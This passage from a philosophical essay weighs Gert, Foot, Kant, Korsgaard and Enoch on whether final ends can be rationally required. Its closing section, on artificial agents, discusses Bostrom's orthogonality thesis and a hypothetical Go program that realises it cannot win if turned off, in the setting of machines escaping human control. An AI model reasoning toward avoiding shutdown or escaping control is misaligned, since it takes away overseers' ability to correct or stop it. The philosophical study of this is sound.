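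By Gert's definition, a being that nothing could harm could never act irrationally. It could have reasons, because a benefit to anyone is a reason, but it would never need one. His argument for endorsing morality would not apply to it either, because other people's fear would not put it at risk. Suppose this being wants to reach the coast, knows that the coast lies to the west, and sets off east. Its reasoning has gone wrong, though it comes to no harm. Gert accepts that "rational" has other uses, so he could call the being irrational in an instrumental sense. He would then need two notions of irrationality, and only the instrumental one would apply to every agent that has ends.

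Foot has no special difficulty with beings that cannot suffer, because her account treats the inability to feel pain as a defect in a human child but not in a member of a species that never feels pain. Her account gives odder results when different rational species meet. Members of an intelligent species might live alone from birth, as octopuses do, and never have needed one another's promises. If one of them promised a human sailor safe passage and then robbed him, Foot would have no obvious ground for calling its will defective, since its kind does not depend on promises. The sailor's will would be defective if he did the same to the creature, unless promises bind human beings only to one another. In "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" (2004), Thompson examines the idea that one person can wrong another only because they share a life form. That idea seems too narrow, since it implies that the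 creature could not wrong the sailor by robbing him.

A rational being might also have no life form. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself. The copy has no parents, and it belongs to no species if species membership depends on descent. Foot would then have no standard for judging how it reasons. Gert would still have one, because a hot stove would hurt the copy and it would be irrational for it to leave its hand there for no reason. His account therefore applies to any rational being that can suffer the harms on his list, whatever its origins, while Foot's applies only to rational beings that belong to a kind.

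### Ends that come from rational agency

Immanuel Kant tried to find ends that bind all rational beings, including any that are not human or cannot suffer. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason, so a rational octopus or Davidson's copy would have it too.

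Humanity is an unusual end because Kant asks people to respect it, not to produce as much of it as possible. In Sylvan's example from *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, I knock before entering your room because I intend to respect your privacy. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in here, not a means of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world. Similarly, a man who refuses to trick a stranger out of her savings respects her capacity to decide for herself, whether or not his refusal makes anyone else more rational.

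In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant names two ends of the ordinary kind that he thinks are required, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He would therefore condemn cruelty that does the cruel person no harm, which Gert considers rationally allowed, and would object to someone who wasted all his talents on counting grass. Gert also thinks it can be rational to choose death over severe and lasting pain, while Kant argues that a man who kills himself to escape misery uses himself merely as a means to a tolerable condition.

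The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has tried to show why a rational agent must accept humanity as an end. The argument in her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. When I act for an end, I treat it as worth pursuing.
2. Most of my ends have no value apart from their mattering to me. Nobody would have reason to collect stamps if no one cared about stamps.
3. So I treat the fact that something matters to me as enough to make it worth pursuing.
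4. This makes sense only if I regard myself, the one to whom things matter, as having value.
5. What I value in myself is my capacity to set ends, which all rational agents share.
6. So I must value it in them too.

Many philosophers reject step 2. Parfit would say that relief from agony is worth pursuing because of what agony is like, not because anyone has chosen relief. Step 4 is also doubtful, because the source of something's value need not be valuable. A fashion among collectors can make a misprinted stamp worth a fortune even if the fashion itself is worth nothing. An egoist will reject step 6, saying that each person's capacity matters only to that person. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public in the way word meanings are, so anyone who understands a stranger's plea to stop hurting him already has some reason to stop. The egoist can answer that he understands the plea but that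 it gives him no reason to stop.

Even if every step worked, the argument would have trouble with the man who wants agony for its own sake. If caring about something can make it worth pursuing, his agony seems worth pursuing too, unless it damages his capacity to set ends, and an hour of it might not. Korsgaard answers that pain is an animal's perception of a reason to change its condition, but this relies on what animals are like and not on rational agency alone. Her theory is therefore stronger than Gert's on cruelty but weaker on agony.

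The philosopher David Enoch raises a more general objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that anyone who doesn't value humanity fails to be a full agent. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without that commitment. He compares this person to a man who moves chess pieces prettily around the board with no interest in checkmate. We can tell the man that he isn't really playing chess, but he can reply that he has no reason to play it. In Enoch's view, the commitments that agency involves give a person reasons only if he already has a reason to be an agent.

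This resembles the question that McDowell's wolf asks about hunting, but Korsgaard has a better reply than Foot does. A wolf can stop hunting and still be a wolf that thinks and chooses, but nobody can ask for reasons without being an agent, because asking for a reason and being ready to act on the answer is already agency. Luca Ferrero develops this reply in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009). Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to win it. The argument has continued since, for example in Olof Leffler's "Rationality, Shmationality: Even Newer Shmagency Worries" (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2024).

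The reply works best if "agency" means only having some ends and some readiness to pursue them, since perhaps nobody can ask for reasons without these. But a torturer has both, so agency in this sense does not commit him to valuing his victim's humanity. If "agency" also includes valuing humanity, the torturer can do without it, and Enoch's question arises again. Korsgaard would deny that anyone can have the first kind of agency without the second. According to Sylvan, by 2009 she held that the requirement to take the means to one's ends is only one aspect of a categorical requirement, which applies whatever a person wants. If she is right, a torturer who chooses effective means to his ends has already accepted more than he realises. But to show this, she still needs the disputed steps from valuing one's own capacity to valuing everyone's.

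### Artificial agents

The question of whether ends can be rational also arises for artificial intelligence. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, so his thesis could be true even if some goals were substantively irrational. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on that reading. But they argue that a machine capable of escaping human control would need general intelligence like that of human beings, who can reflect on their goals and revise them. They imagine a Go-playing program that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, and they see no good reason why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at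 Go. However, a program could reflect on its goals and still keep them. If it checked only whether they were consistent, it would need only structural rationality and might go on counting sand. Müller and Cannon need substantive rationality to expect a program to give up a goal because the goal is bad. There must be reasons against some final goals, and a general intelligence must be able to recognise them. It must also act on them. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine might see what it ought to do and lack any motivation to do it, but they think anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it.
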